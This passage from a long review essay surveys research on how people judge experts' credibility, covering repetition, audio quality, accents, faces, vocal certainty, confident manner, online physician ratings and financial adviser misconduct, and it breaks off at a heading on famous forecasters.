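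Udry and Barber (2024) report in *The illusory truth effect* that repetition increases belief even in claims that are implausible or contradict what people already know. But Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, found no such effect when people paid attention to whether the claims were accurate. A patient who asks herself whether a clinic's leaflet is true as she reads it should therefore be less likely to be misled by repetition than one who keeps seeing the clinic's slogan on buses.

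Repetition may account for part of the illusion of consensus. When four articles quote the same economist, readers see her forecast four times. In the experiment on Japan's economy, this kind of false consensus raised people's agreement by 13 points. Some of that increase may have come from familiarity with the forecast rather than from any judgment about how many experts agreed.

Most of these experiments don't attribute the statements to anyone. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* describes an experiment in which participants knew whether each statement came from an expert, a layperson or an unknown source. Some statements came with pictures that offered no evidence but presumably made them easier to process. Participants relied on the source and ignored the pictures. But pictures may be too weak a test. In earlier work by Unkelbach and Greifeneder, advice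 about whether statements were true influenced participants, but repetition still increased their belief. So knowing where a claim comes from doesn't necessarily cancel the effect of having heard it before.

### Sound quality

In *Good Sound, Good Research* (2018), Eryn Newman and Norbert Schwarz tested whether poor sound makes people think less of a scientist. They used identical recordings of conference talks and radio interviews in high or low audio quality. According to USC Today, 97 people in the first experiment saw short clips of two talks, one with good sound and one with poor sound. They thought the talk with poor sound was worse, its speaker less intelligent and less likeable, and the research less important. The interviews gave similar results. In *Sound and Credibility in the Virtual Court* (2021), Newman, Redman and colleagues found that poor audio also lowered people's ratings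 of witnesses and the weight they gave to the evidence.

Poor sound makes speakers seem less credible even when listeners can understand every word, so the effect can't be explained by people sensibly giving less weight to testimony they only half heard. Scholl and his colleagues Robert Walter-Terrill and Joan Ongchoco showed this in 2025 with recordings that sounded tinny, as they would through a cheap microphone, but were fully comprehensible. According to their abstract, reprinted on Language Log, listeners found speakers who sounded tinny less intelligent, less credible, less hireable and less attractive as dates. This held for men and women, for different accents and even for computer-generated voices. Scientific American reports that more than 5,100 people took part in total.

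*Audiovisual quality impacts assessments of job candidates in video interviews* describes two similar experiments that varied the quality of the picture as well as the sound. The table shows how much difference good quality made in some of these experiments. The last column again converts this difference into a chance, here the chance that a random person who got the good version gives a higher rating than one who got the poor version.

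| Recording | What people rated | Difference (standard deviations) | Chance of a higher rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human voice | Hireability | 0.35 | 60% |
| Computer voice | Hireability | 0.43 | 62% |
| Computer voice | Intelligence | 0.20 | 56% |
| Video interview | Hireability | 0.44 | 62% |

In one of the two experiments in *Audiovisual quality impacts assessments of job candidates in video interviews*, the researchers warned participants that picture and sound quality could bias them. Participants still preferred the candidates in the higher-quality videos. They may have been unable to correct for the bias, or they may have thought the quality was relevant, because somebody who sends an employer a tinny recording has perhaps not prepared carefully. This could be why the computer voice lowered ratings of hireability more than ratings of intelligence, since carelessness has more to do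 with hireability. It can't be the whole explanation if the effect on intelligence ratings is real.

It is not yet clear whether the microphone effect is as reliable as the original samples suggest. In *Replication of Superficial Auditory (Dis)fluency Biases Higher-Level Social Judgment*, Barnstone (2025) repeated the hiring experiments with 248 people, using the original recordings and a preregistered plan, and found no effect on hireability. His replication has not been peer reviewed, and it was much smaller than the originals. After he excluded 31 people, 217 remained, and a study of that size would miss a true effect of 0.35 about a quarter of the time. The result casts more doubt on the size of the effect than on its existence.

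### Foreign accents

Listeners may believe a speaker with a foreign accent less because the accent can make speech harder to follow, because they hold a stereotype about foreigners, or both. Lev-Ari and Keysar (2010) tried to isolate the effect of difficulty in an experiment that Lorenzoni, Faccio and Navarrete (2024) describe in *Does Foreign-Accented Speech Affect Credibility?* Native English speakers listened to 45 trivia statements, such as "Ants don't sleep", and marked on a 14-centimeter line how true each seemed. Three of the voices were native, three had a mild accent and three had a heavy one. The researchers told listeners that the speakers were only reciting statements a native speaker had supplied, so prejudice about what foreigners know should not have mattered. Listeners still rated the statements as less true when they heard them in a foreign accent.

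Other researchers have had trouble repeating this result. Souza and Markman used the same statements with Brazilian and Korean accents and found no difference. They also played statements through background noise, which makes speech harder to hear without making the speaker sound foreign, and the noise didn't affect belief either. Stocker found no effect in Switzerland with four different accents. Two other teams partly confirmed the original result. Boduch-Grabka and Lev-Ari found the effect again with Polish accents, and it shrank when people had listened to the accent beforehand, as it should if the effort of understanding is the cause.

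Lorenzoni and colleagues ran their own test with 60 Italians. Half heard 20 native speakers, and the other half heard 20 foreigners from 16 countries, so that nobody could get used to a particular accent. Participants rated the statements from 1 to 6. Hearing a statement a second time raised its rating by 0.59 points when the accent was native and 0.65 when it was foreign. Among statements heard only once, those from native speakers were rated 0.08 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

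This is only weak evidence against an effect of accent. The listeners rated the foreign speakers 5.07 out of 6 for intelligibility and the native speakers 5.30, so the accents apparently caused little difficulty that listeners could have mistaken for a sign that the statements were false. The experiment also had 30 people in each group, so it could have missed a modest effect.

A separate group of 109 Italians rated the same voices on 11 traits and gave foreigners lower ratings on eight, including competence (4.69 against 5.20 on a seven-point scale) and honesty (4.14 against 4.72). None of these ratings helped to predict how true the recited statements seemed to the main group.

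The knee patient, by contrast, is hearing her surgeon's own judgment when he says that her cartilage won't heal. If his accent makes him seem less competent, she is likely to hold that against his advice. Because Lev-Ari and Keysar had speakers recite trivia, the speakers' own knowledge didn't matter, which made the experiment a cleaner test of fluency but a poorer guide to how people treat a foreign expert. In an earlier study by Lorenzoni and colleagues, people found written statements more believable when they were attributed to a foreign speaker rather than a native one. The researchers suggest that participants credited the foreigner with knowing things that they themselves did not.

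The effort of listening seems to explain only a little of what people think of accented speakers. In *Exposure to nonnative-accented speech reduces listening effort and improves social judgments*, ease of listening accounted for about 2% to 7% of the variance in judgments such as competence and warmth. *Essentialist beliefs about accented speakers moderate the effect of processing fluency* (2026) also separates stereotypes from the frustration of having to listen hard. A minute or two of listening can make an accent noticeably easier to follow, so a surgeon with an accent might reduce a patient's frustration by chatting before giving the diagnosis, though chatting will do less to change what the patient already thinks of foreigners.

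### Judging speakers and judging claims

The failures to replicate came from experiments in which people judged how true trivia statements seemed. The evidence that color contrast, background noise or accents change those judgments is weak or mixed. The effects of poor audio come mostly from experiments in which people judged a person, such as a scientist, a witness or a job applicant. Similarly, in the humility experiments by Koetke and colleagues, Dr. Moore's manner changed trust in her far more than belief in her research.

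One possible reason is that a statement like "Ants don't sleep" gives people little to interpret, while judging someone's intelligence requires some evidence, and the voice is readily available. Researchers may also have made fewer attempts to replicate the audio studies. Repetition is the exception, since it reliably affects belief in the claim itself, perhaps because familiarity is more closely related to truth than print color is.

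How smoothly someone speaks also affects judgments of the person. In *Social and Cognitive Impressions of Adults Who Do and Do Not Stutter*, listeners heard recordings of people reading aloud and rated those who stuttered as lower in cognitive ability, less likeable and more anxious. Because the speakers were reading, their choice of words can't have given listeners any evidence of ability. Stuttering is not a valid indicator of cognitive ability, and a patient who treated it as one might pass over an excellent surgeon.

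### Plain and technical language

Ease of understanding is harder to study than ease of perceiving, because simplifying the words often changes the content too. Hawkins and Hoch, cited by Lorenzoni and colleagues, found that repeating a statement increased belief in it more when people considered it easy to understand. They reasoned that a difficult statement connects only weakly with what people already know, so repeating it has less effect.

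People don't always take difficulty as a sign of falsehood. In the experiment by Hoogeveen and colleagues, people found gibberish fairly credible when it came from a scientist. Some of Biermann and Taddicken's participants likewise accepted a feigned expert who used scientific terms. Listeners expect experts to be hard to follow, so they can attribute the difficulty to the subject. They can't do this as readily when a neighbor is hard to follow on an everyday subject. Neither experiment compared the same advice in plain and technical words, so although both show that people can believe difficult language, they don't show that the difficulty makes it more credible.

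Plain language can also lead people to conclude that they can judge an explanation without an expert, a risk psychologists call the easiness effect. For example, a clear explanation from the surgeon might make the knee patient confident enough to settle the matter herself, even though she still lacks the knowledge to justify that confidence.

### When fluency is a useful cue

People may rely on fluency to judge truth because statements that are easy to process are usually true. Unkelbach's *Reversing the Truth Effect* (2007) tested this idea by giving participants a learning phase in which such statements tended to be false. Afterwards, they treated ease as a sign of falsehood. After learning that statements in easy-to-read colors tended to be false, participants were also less inclined to believe statements they had seen before, so the reversal carried over from one kind of ease to another.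 People seem to learn what ease indicates, and to revise this when the pattern changes, rather than automatically taking ease as a sign of truth.

The feeling of familiarity that comes from repetition might be informative, because a question usually has many possible wrong answers and errors tend to scatter among them. Suppose that 100 people mention where Osorno is. Sixty correctly say Chile, and the other 40 split evenly among Peru, Argentina, Bolivia and Spain. Someone who hears them all will hear the right answer six times as often as any wrong one, although 40% of what she hears is false. If all 40 say Argentina instead, perhaps because they read the same bad atlas, she will hear the right answer only 1.5 times as often as the wrong one. If an Argentine tourist board then pays for another 30 mentions, the wrong answer becomes the more familiar one. Familiarity is therefore a useful cue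 when people's mistakes are mostly independent, which is the same condition that makes agreement among experts useful.

The evidence is less encouraging for ease of reading. People find statements they know to be true easier to read than statements they know to be false. But when they don't know whether a statement is true, true statements are no easier to read than false ones. Ease therefore reflects what a reader already believes, and it can't help a layperson judge an unfamiliar claim. It may even mislead her, since an advice leaflet that matches her mistaken idea about joints will seem easy to read.

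Clear explanation and smooth delivery are probably better evidence of expertise than clear print, at least when the speaker has not rehearsed. A surgeon who describes the same operation every week will describe it smoothly whether or not he is good at deciding who needs it. When a patient asks what would happen if she waited a year, he has to work from what he knows, so a clear, specific answer is better evidence of his expertise than his standard speech.

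Even then, the surgeon may give a fluent answer that is wrong, and the patient may not notice. The Association for Psychological Science's *Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence* warns that people may have difficulty detecting the errors of AI language models on topics they don't know well. In support, it cites a 2024 paper by Bower and colleagues on how experts and novices judge other people's knowledge from their language. The patient would face the same difficulty with her surgeon's answer. She could write it down and show it to a second surgeon, who would know enough to check it and would read it without hearing how it was delivered.

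## Experiments on faces, voices and demeanor

A patient who meets her surgeon in person, rather than reading his advice on paper, can see his face and hear his voice, and she will have an impression of him before he discusses her knee.

Researchers measure such impressions by showing strangers a photograph or a few seconds of silent video, or playing them a voice, and asking how competent, honest or likeable the person seems. They then compare the ratings with how other people received the person's work or, less often, with how good the work was. The raters have to be strangers because knowing someone can change how that person looks to them. *Good conduct makes your face attractive*, for example, is about how people's view of someone's personality alters how attractive they find that person's face.

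Gheorghiu, Callan and Skylark, in *A thin slice of science communication*, describe two well-known results. Ambady and Rosenthal (1993) had strangers rate instructors from silent 10-second clips of their lectures, and the ratings predicted how the instructors' students evaluated them at the end of the semester. Todorov and colleagues (2005) found that people's judgments of candidates' competence from campaign photographs predicted who won elections to the US Congress.

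These correlations have several possible explanations. Students and voters may judge by appearance, but students may also have preferred lively instructors because lively teaching is good teaching, in which case the clips revealed something real. Strong candidates may have had the money for better photographers. The correlations also don't measure cue validity, since a popular instructor may teach badly and a winning candidate may govern badly.

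### Scientists' faces

Gheorghiu, Callan and Skylark (2017), in *Facial appearance affects science communication*, used photographs of real scientists. They asked which faces made people interested in a scientist's work, and which looked like the face of a "good scientist", someone who does important, high-quality research. Scientists who looked competent and moral scored higher on both. Attractive scientists drew more interest but looked less like good scientists. Looking sociable also made scientists seem less like good scientists.

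The answers probably differed because people judged quality by comparing each face with their idea of a scientist, who is neither glamorous nor very sociable, but didn't need that comparison to say whose work interested them. Some of the YouTube viewers in Biermann and Taddicken's study similarly trusted speakers who behaved as they expected a scientist to.

Gheorghiu and colleagues then paired the faces with news stories about research that other people had done. The faces influenced which stories people chose, and the influence was stronger when people expected to watch a video than when they expected to read an article. People also judged research more favorably when it seemed to come from a competent-looking scientist. Because the experimenters assigned the faces to the stories, the quality of the work can't explain the difference. This effect was quite small, even though the experiment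 compared some of the most and least competent-looking faces.

### Impressions of TED speakers

In the news experiments, the scientist's face was unrelated to the text. Gheorghiu and colleagues therefore turned to TED talks, lectures of about ten minutes that millions of people watch online. They chose 100 talks on science and cut three 10-second clips from each. Seventy-three students watched the clips without sound and each rated all the speakers on competence, morality, sociability or attractiveness. Another 300 people each watched five complete talks and rated them. Their answers fell into two groups, one about the quality of the research and the other about how entertaining the talk was. The table shows how strongly the impressions from the silent clips correlated with the ratings of the full talks.

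| Impression from the silent clip | Correlation with rated research quality | Correlation with entertainment value |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | −0.05 | 0.02 |
| Morality | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Sociability | −0.06 | −0.04 |
| Attractiveness | 0.15 | 0.01 |

All of these figures could easily be due to chance. The data on apparent competence and research quality were about seven times as likely if the two were uncorrelated as if they were correlated. The 95% interval for the correlation ran from −0.24 to 0.15. Even at the upper end, looking competent would account for only about 2% of the variation in rated quality.

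The number of online views, a rough measure of a talk's success with ordinary audiences, had no clear relation to the four impressions either. Gheorghiu and colleagues had expected impressions from the clips to be predictive. They favor the explanation that viewers learn so much about a speaker's competence from ten minutes of talk that a first glance no longer matters. Their viewers also sat alone in a cubicle with headphones on, whereas a voter may see little of a candidate except a photograph. Researchers who found no effect of faces on elections or trials may also have had trouble publishing their results.

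If this explanation is right, the surgeon's face is likely to sway the knee patient less during a long consultation than when she picks his photograph from a hospital's website.

### Whether looks reveal competence

There is little evidence that impressions based on faces are accurate. *Good conduct makes your face attractive* notes that attractiveness does not reliably predict competence or personality, although some studies suggest a partial link between people's faces and their personalities. Todorov and Porter reported in 2014 that first impressions also vary between photographs of the same person, which limits how informative a photograph can be. Suppose that half of the variation in how competent surgeons look comes from the lighting and the angle, and the other half from the surgeons. A rating based on one photograph could then correlate at most √0.5, or about 0.71, with skill or any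 other lasting quality of the surgeon.

Selection can make looking like an expert a bad sign among the people chosen, even if looks were unrelated to the quality of ideas among the applicants. Suppose 200 people apply to give a talk, with 50 in each combination of good or bad ideas and looking or not looking like an expert. The organizers accept everyone who has both good ideas and the look of an expert, half of those who have only one, and nobody who has neither. Of the 75 speakers who look like experts, 50 (67%) have good ideas, compared with all 25 of the speakers who don't look like experts.

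Gheorghiu and colleagues point out that the TED study would have missed a real preference for competent-looking speakers if those speakers tended to give worse talks, because the two effects would have canceled out. They suggest having people rate the transcripts, to judge the talks without the influence of the speaker's looks. Similarly, if the patient's hospital hires surgeons partly for their presence, she might do better with the one who doesn't look like a surgeon.

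### How certainty sounds

People can hear uncertainty in a speaker's voice. In most studies of recorded speech, unsure speakers talk more quietly and more slowly, and their pitch rises. Many of these recordings come from actors or volunteers asked to express doubt, so they may show how people perform doubt rather than which cues listeners use. Pitch, loudness and speed also tend to change together in ordinary speech, so their effects are hard to separate.

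In *Listeners' perceptions of the certainty and honesty of a speaker*, Goupil, Ponsot and colleagues (2021) avoided both problems by recording meaningless words and using a computer to vary the pitch, loudness and length of the sounds at random. Twenty French speakers heard 880 pairs of recordings in each of two sessions a week apart. Both recordings in a pair contained the same word in the same person's voice. Listeners picked the one that sounded more certain in one session and the one that sounded more dishonest in the other.

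The researchers then averaged the chosen recordings and compared them with the average of the rejected ones, a technique called reverse correlation. If pitch falls at the end of the "certain" recordings but not the others, listeners must be treating a falling pitch as a sign of certainty, even if none of them could have said so.

Falling pitch made a speaker sound more certain. The average length of the sounds also affected judgments of certainty. Average pitch and average loudness had no detectable effect, so a deep or booming voice did not by itself make a speaker sound surer. Loudness did matter at particular moments within a word, and listeners also responded to how much the pitch and the length of the sounds varied.

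The pattern for honesty was very similar, which is a problem for honest experts who have doubts. A surgeon who is thinking hard about whether to operate may sound to his patient as if he is hiding something.

Goupil and colleagues trace the pattern to breathing. Air pressure drops as a person breathes out, so pitch and loudness normally fall toward the end of an utterance, but mental effort disturbs this fall. Effortless speech may therefore naturally fall in pitch. On this view, doubt and lying sound alike because both take effort. Listeners with different native languages also recognized the pattern, as one would expect if it comes from the body rather than a learned convention.

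At best, then, the voice indicates how hard the speaker is working. This is somewhat related to knowledge, since people usually find it easier to say what they know well. But a careful surgeon may work harder on a question than a careless one, and anyone can let their pitch fall on purpose. Listeners seem to allow for this. When Goupil and colleagues told listeners that speakers might be trying to deceive, they still heard the same voices as certain, but disagreed much more about whether those voices were honest.

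The speakers in these experiments used meaningless words, so listeners heard no claims they could believe. The experiments therefore show what makes a voice sound certain, but not how much that certainty persuades people. The advice experiments on stated confidence give some reason to expect a modest effect. For instance, Pulford's pairs did no worse by instant message than face to face.

### Confident manner and status

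People also show how sure they are by how they behave in a group. In three of the six studies in *A status-enhancement account of overconfidence*, Anderson, Brion and colleagues (2012) found that people who overrated their own abilities gained higher status, in both short-lived and longer-lasting groups. In a fourth study, they used Brunswik's lens model to examine which behaviors gave these people the advantage. Overconfident people spoke first, dominated the conversation, sounded authoritative and deferred little to others.

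In the lens model's terms, this behavior is a valid cue to what a person believes about his own ability, and the group uses it as a cue to the ability itself. The belief is often accurate. In Pulford's experiments, the better-informed partners usually spoke first, and others benefited from following them. But groups respond the same way to overconfident people, who lack the ability they believe they have.

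The evidence conflicts on whether overconfident people lose their advantage once the group finds out how good they are. In Tenney's earlier experiments, confident witnesses lost credibility as soon as participants learned of the witnesses' errors. But when Kennedy, Anderson and Moore (2013) gave people clear information about how others had performed, overconfident people kept their status and were no worse off than people who judged themselves accurately.

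### Overconfidence in words and in manner

Researchers from both projects worked together on *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (Tenney, Meikle and colleagues, 2019). They noticed that in the earlier studies the witnesses had put their confidence into words, while the group members had mostly shown it through posture and tone of voice.

In their first experiment, 444 people guessed emotions from photographs of faces and then chose a partner for a second round from two men, one confident and one cautious. Each participant's chance of winning $50 depended on the pair's average score. Some participants read statements in which the confident man wrote that he had done better than the vast majority in the practice round, and the cautious man wrote that he had probably scored below average. Others watched videos of about 30 seconds in which the men mentioned only such things as where they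 were from. The confident man stretched his arms over the neighboring chairs and spoke firmly, while the cautious man looked down and spoke softly.

After choosing a candidate, participants learned that both had scored below average, and chose again. Tenney and colleagues repeated the experiment with female candidates, and then with student participants, some of whom met the male candidates in person. The students learned that both candidates had average scores. The table shows how many participants chose the confident candidate.

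| Candidates | How they showed confidence or caution | Before learning the scores | After learning the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | In writing | 68% | 40% |
| Men | By manner, on video | 69% | 67% |
| Women | In writing | 69% | 38% |
| Women | By manner, on video | 71% | 66% |
| Men, with students choosing | In writing | 60% | 37% |
| Men, with students choosing | By manner, in person | 66% | 65% |

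At first, confidence helped candidates whether they expressed it in writing or through their demeanor. After participants learned the scores, most chose the cautious candidate over the one who had boasted in writing, but the candidate who had only acted confident kept nearly all of his support.

Participants' ratings suggest that they did not forgive the confident manner, although this result makes it look as if they did. Before and after learning the scores, they also rated from 1 to 6 how much they wanted to work with each candidate and trusted him to do well. These are the averages for the first experiment.

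| Candidate | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Confident in writing | 4.39 | 2.80 |
| Confident by manner | 4.12 | 2.82 |
| Cautious in writing | 3.19 | 3.19 |
| Cautious by manner | 3.07 | 2.45 |

Ratings of both confident men fell a long way and ended up level. The largest difference afterwards was between the cautious men. The one who had written, correctly, that he probably scored below average lost nothing, while the one who had only looked timid lost more than half a point. The women's ratings show the same pattern. So in these two experiments, participants mainly rewarded a candidate for saying something modest and true, much as people in the earlier witness experiments gave credit for justified doubt. The written boast clearly lowered ratings more than the confident manner did (0.89 points against 0.41) only among the students, who learned of average scores.

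### Plausible deniability

Tenney and colleagues attribute the difference between words and manner to plausible deniability. A score can refute a man's claim to have beaten almost everyone. But if he conveys confidence only through a loud voice, nobody can tell whether he is 60% or 95% sure, or whether he is sure about this task or just a confident person. If he fails, he can say that he never claimed to be good at it.

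They tested this in their third experiment, with 462 people, by having both candidates respond to their poor scores by saying that they had expected them and had never been confident. Participants rated how believable each man was from 1 to 6. The man who had only acted confident scored 3.63, and the one who had boasted in writing scored 2.33. Among the cautious men, the one who had shown caution only in his manner scored 4.05, and the one who had put it in writing scored 4.98. The vagueness of manner therefore protects a confident person from blame, but it also keeps a modest person from getting full credit for modesty.

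The written and nonverbal confidence had also differed in subject, though, because the statements were about the practice round and the videos were about the candidates' backgrounds. Perhaps people find a confident manner so appealing that they will forgive it whatever it refers to. In the fourth experiment, all 536 participants in the analysis therefore saw the same videos of two men tapping answers on a tablet, one nodding and moving fluently, the other hesitating. Tenney and colleagues told half of the participants that the men were doing the emotion test and the other half that they were rating products.

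When the men were supposedly rating products, the share of participants choosing the confident man fell from 77% to 63% after they learned the emotion scores. When the men were supposedly doing the test, it fell from 83% to 47%, so he lost his lead but did not clearly fall behind the cautious man. His nods and gestures were the same in both cases, but he lost far more support when people thought he was expressing confidence about the test.

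In the last experiment, 302 students played managers and watched five-second videos of two employees advising them on business decisions. Each adviser turned out to be right once and wrong once, but one seemed confident about both decisions and the other about only one. Some students watched without sound, so they could see that an adviser was confident but not hear what he was confident about. A second group also heard the advisers, and a third also read how confident each said he was. The table shows how many students thought the adviser who seemed confident both times was better at the job.

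| What students had to go on | Before learning the outcomes | After learning the outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Silent video | 73% | 56% |
| Video with sound | 83% | 45% |
| Video with sound and a written statement | 71% | 42% |

In the silent version, the confident adviser lost most of his lead. He fell behind in the other two, with shares of 45% and 42%, but these deficits could be due to chance. The result was clearer when students had to say which adviser was right about another decision. The cautious adviser won the backing of 62% with sound and 68% with the written statement, but only 43% without sound.

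The middle row matters most for the theory. These students heard no explicit statement of confidence, only a firm voice recommending a particular decision, and still turned against the adviser when the decision failed. Using voice and posture instead of words therefore doesn't protect an overconfident person unless it keeps others from tying his confidence to a claim.

Patients can easily confuse a confident manner with a confident claim. A surgeon who walks in briskly and shakes hands firmly hasn't promised anything, and if the operation fails, his patient may still think him capable but unlucky. If he tells her just as firmly that she will be walking without pain in six weeks, she can hold him to it. She can also take away his deniability by asking how sure he is, and of what. Tenney and colleagues suggest that a person's friends and colleagues may see through a confident manner more easily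 because they know how he behaves when he is right. Most patients don't see their surgeon often enough to learn this.

### Gender, race and age

The videos and photographs also show an expert's gender, race and approximate age. Gheorghiu and colleagues cite research that found such characteristics bias many social judgments. Their TED study, whose plan they registered in advance, found no such bias in ratings of the talks. Viewers' ratings of research quality correlated at 0.11 with the speaker being a woman, 0.06 with the speaker not being white and −0.18 with apparent age, and none of these correlations was statistically significant. Talks by women had slightly fewer views online, but the evidence was about evenly balanced for and against a real difference.

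Equal ratings don't prove equal treatment, because the speakers had been selected by invitation. Only 34 of the 100 were women and 15 were not white. If women needed better ideas than men to be invited, the women's talks would have been better on average, and viewers who rated them the same as the men's would have been underrating them.

Tenney and colleagues repeated their first experiment with female candidates because people might react differently to confidence in women. Participants chose the confident woman about as often as others had chosen the confident man, but no participant chose between a man and a woman. The last experiment came closer to making that comparison for race, with one European American and one South Asian American actor as the advisers. The actors swapped roles between participants, and it made no consistent difference which of them played the confident adviser.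 With only one actor from each group, though, a bias could have gone unnoticed if the man it worked against happened to be the better actor.

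## Records of real choices of doctors, financial advisers and pundits

Participants in the advice experiments risked little more than a lottery ticket or a few dollars. The knee patient has far more at stake and can ask friends, read reviews and take weeks to decide, so she might judge experts better than people do in a laboratory.

The experts in records of real choices differ in skill, so researchers can check how good the highly rated doctors or famous forecasters are and estimate how well ratings and fame predict skill (their cue validity). But ratings and fame aren't assigned at random, so it is harder than in an experiment to tell what caused a choice.

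### Ratings and quality of care

Daskivich, Houman and colleagues (2018), in *Online physician ratings fail to predict actual performance on measures of quality*, compared patients' ratings of 78 specialists on five websites with reviews by primary care physicians, reviews by administrators, and a performance score that included 30-day readmissions, length of stay and cost. Ratings did not significantly predict any of these three measures on any website. Depending on the website, between 5% and 32% of the specialists in the bottom quarter for performance were also in the bottom quarter for ratings. If ratings were unrelated to performance, the figure would be about 25%.

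With only 78 doctors, the study would miss a true correlation of 0.2 more often than not. Okike, Peter-Bibb and colleagues (2016), in *Association Between Physician Online Rating and Quality of Care*, looked at 614 heart surgeons in five American states that publish death rates after bypass surgery, adjusted for how ill the patients were. The correlation between online ratings and death rates was −0.06, meaning that higher-rated surgeons lost slightly fewer patients, but this could easily be due to chance.

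Luck affects both ratings and death rates. The typical rating came from only four reviews. A surgeon whose patients each have a 1.7% risk of dying has about a one in five chance of losing none of his next 100 patients, and about a one in ten chance of losing four or more. If only 30% of the variation in each measure reflected lasting differences between surgeons, the observed correlation would be √(0.3 × 0.3), or 0.3, times the underlying one, so −0.06 would correspond to −0.2. A patient today learns almost nothing about a surgeon's death rate from his star rating, but she might learn something if each surgeon had hundreds of reviews.

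Patients' ratings did not match other doctors' opinions well either. *The Validity of Online Patient Ratings of Physicians* (McGrath, Priestley and colleagues, 2018) compared 1,142 doctors on a peer-reviewed list of "America's Top Doctors" with about 40,000 others. Patients' ratings of the two groups did not differ overall, although they differed in four specialties, including pediatrics.

Some researchers have found a positive link. In *Can We Trust Online Physician Ratings?*, Lu and Rui studied heart surgeons in Florida. According to Purdue University, Lu was startled by an early finding that surgeons with higher ratings also had higher death rates. The likely reason, based on an earlier version of the paper, is that sicker patients tended to choose five-star surgeons. The table uses invented numbers for two surgeons, who each treat 100 patients, to show how this can make the better surgeon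 look worse.

| Surgeon | High-risk patients | Their risk of dying | Low-risk patients | Their risk of dying | Overall death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five stars | 60 | 5% | 40 | 1% | 3.4% |
| Two stars | 20 | 6% | 80 | 1.5% | 2.4% |

The five-star surgeon is safer for both kinds of patient, but more of that surgeon's patients die overall. Lu and Rui therefore focused on patients who arrived through the emergency department, who presumably had little time to compare surgeons, and modeled the remaining differences in their health. In this analysis, surgeons with fewer than four stars had significantly higher death rates than those with four or more.

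Chen (2018) used a much larger sample in *User-Generated Physician Ratings*, matching 36,787 doctors on the review site Yelp with professional directories and Medicare data. The table shows some differences between one-star and five-star doctors.

| Measure of quality | Average | Difference between one star and five stars |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor has passed a specialty board's exam | 73% | +12 points |
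| Eligible patients get a recommended mammogram | 67% | +2.5 points |
| Diabetic patients get a recommended eye exam | 52% | +0.8 points |

Patients of higher-rated doctors also had fewer hospital admissions that good primary care might have prevented. Chen and Lee (2024), in *User-Generated Physician Ratings and Their Effects on Patients' Physician Choices*, again found that higher-rated doctors had better credentials, followed guidelines more closely and had healthier patients. Some of this may be due to the patients, since people who keep up with their screening may also be choosier about doctors, but that doesn't explain the doctors' better credentials.

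These results are compatible with the studies that did not find a link. The differences in recommended exams are far too small for a study of 78 doctors to detect. Chen's doctors were also disproportionately in primary care, where a patient may see the same doctor for years and so have more chances to notice mistakes.

### What patients rate and how they choose

Chen had people classify a sample of Yelp reviews. Of the 781 reviews that two readers classified the same way, 81% described service, such as friendliness, and 44% described clinical matters, such as treatment. A patient who takes away two stars because the receptionist was rude isn't judging the surgeon's skill, so the next patient may be wrong to take the stars as a sign of it.

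In *Comparing the Impact of Online Ratings and Report Cards on Patient Choice*, Li and colleagues (2021) matched about 10,700 bypass operations in Pennsylvania with the surgeon's rating on the website Vitals and with his official report card, which showed whether fewer of his patients had died than expected. Patients were about 22% more likely to choose a surgeon when his average rating was at least four stars than when it was lower. A good report card made no detectable difference, although it is the kind of track record that Goldman recommended.

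The contrast between stars and report cards is less certain than it looks. Surgeons with a good report card performed only 6% of the operations, so the estimate of the report card's effect is imprecise. In four checks with different samples or definitions, the effect of a high online rating was about half as large, and in three of them it was not clearly different from the effect of the report card. Patients were also more likely to choose a surgeon with no online rating than one with a high rating. That is odd if they were using stars to find the best surgeon, and it suggests that something else was changing as reviews accumulated over the decade.

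A change such as hiring a friendlier receptionist can bring a doctor both more stars and more patients. To isolate the effect of ratings, Chen used the fact that some reviewers are harsh about everything, including restaurants. A doctor who happens to attract harsh reviewers gets a lower rating for reasons unrelated to his care. From these chance differences, Chen estimated that an extra star brought a doctor 1.2% more Medicare patients and 1.9% more revenue.

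Those effects are smaller than people's own statements would suggest. *Correlation of Online Physician Rating Subscores and Association With Overall Satisfaction* cites a survey of 1,000 surgical patients at the Mayo Clinic, in which 75% said they would choose a doctor based on ratings alone. However, Medicare patients are mostly elderly, and Chen found larger effects for doctors with younger and better-educated patients.

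### Financial advisers with misconduct records

Clients of American financial advisers can look up an adviser's disciplinary record and customer disputes in BrokerCheck, a database published by FINRA, the body that oversees brokers. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019) found misconduct on the records of about 7% of the roughly 1.2 million advisers registered between 2005 and 2015. About a third of these had offended more than once. The median settlement paid to a client was $40,000.

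An adviser's misconduct record helps predict future misconduct. Egan and colleagues found that past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. If 7% of advisers have a record, they account for roughly 0.07 × 5 = 35% of new cases. Clients could therefore avoid about a third of the misconduct by not hiring these advisers.

Yet most offenders stay in business. About half lose their jobs after misconduct, and 44% of those find work in the industry within a year. That leaves roughly

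0.5 + 0.5 × 0.44 = 0.72

or 72% of offenders still working in the industry a year later. Those who change firms take a 10% pay cut on average and tend to join firms that already employ more offenders. In a later article, *The Problem of Good Conduct among Financial Advisers* (2024), the same researchers put the share of advisers with a history of serious misconduct at about one in fifteen, so it had hardly changed.

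Misconduct by financial advisers is most common at firms that serve ordinary investors rather than institutions or the very rich, and in counties with less education, more elderly people and higher incomes. Egan and colleagues argue that some firms in effect specialize in misconduct and serve clients who don't know misconduct records exist or can't interpret them, while others use a clean reputation to attract better-informed clients.

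This explanation is plausible, but the data on where offenders work don't show why clients hired them. Egan and colleagues could not see whether a client had looked at BrokerCheck, and the victims in a county with many elderly residents may not be elderly themselves. The count also includes only misconduct that somebody noticed and reported. People in rich counties have more money to lose and may complain more often, which could account for part of the link with income.

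Clients may also have few alternatives. Reuter and Schoar (2024), in *Demand-side and Supply-side Constraints in the Market for Financial Advice*, point out that households with little financial knowledge are the least likely to detect misconduct but more likely to benefit from advice, possibly even from an adviser with a conflict of interest. Someone who would otherwise keep all her savings in cash might do better with such an adviser than with none. In Leong and Zaki's laboratory study of financial advice, investors overrated advisers even after seeing their results repeatedly, and real clients may never look at an adviser's record.

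### Famous forecasters

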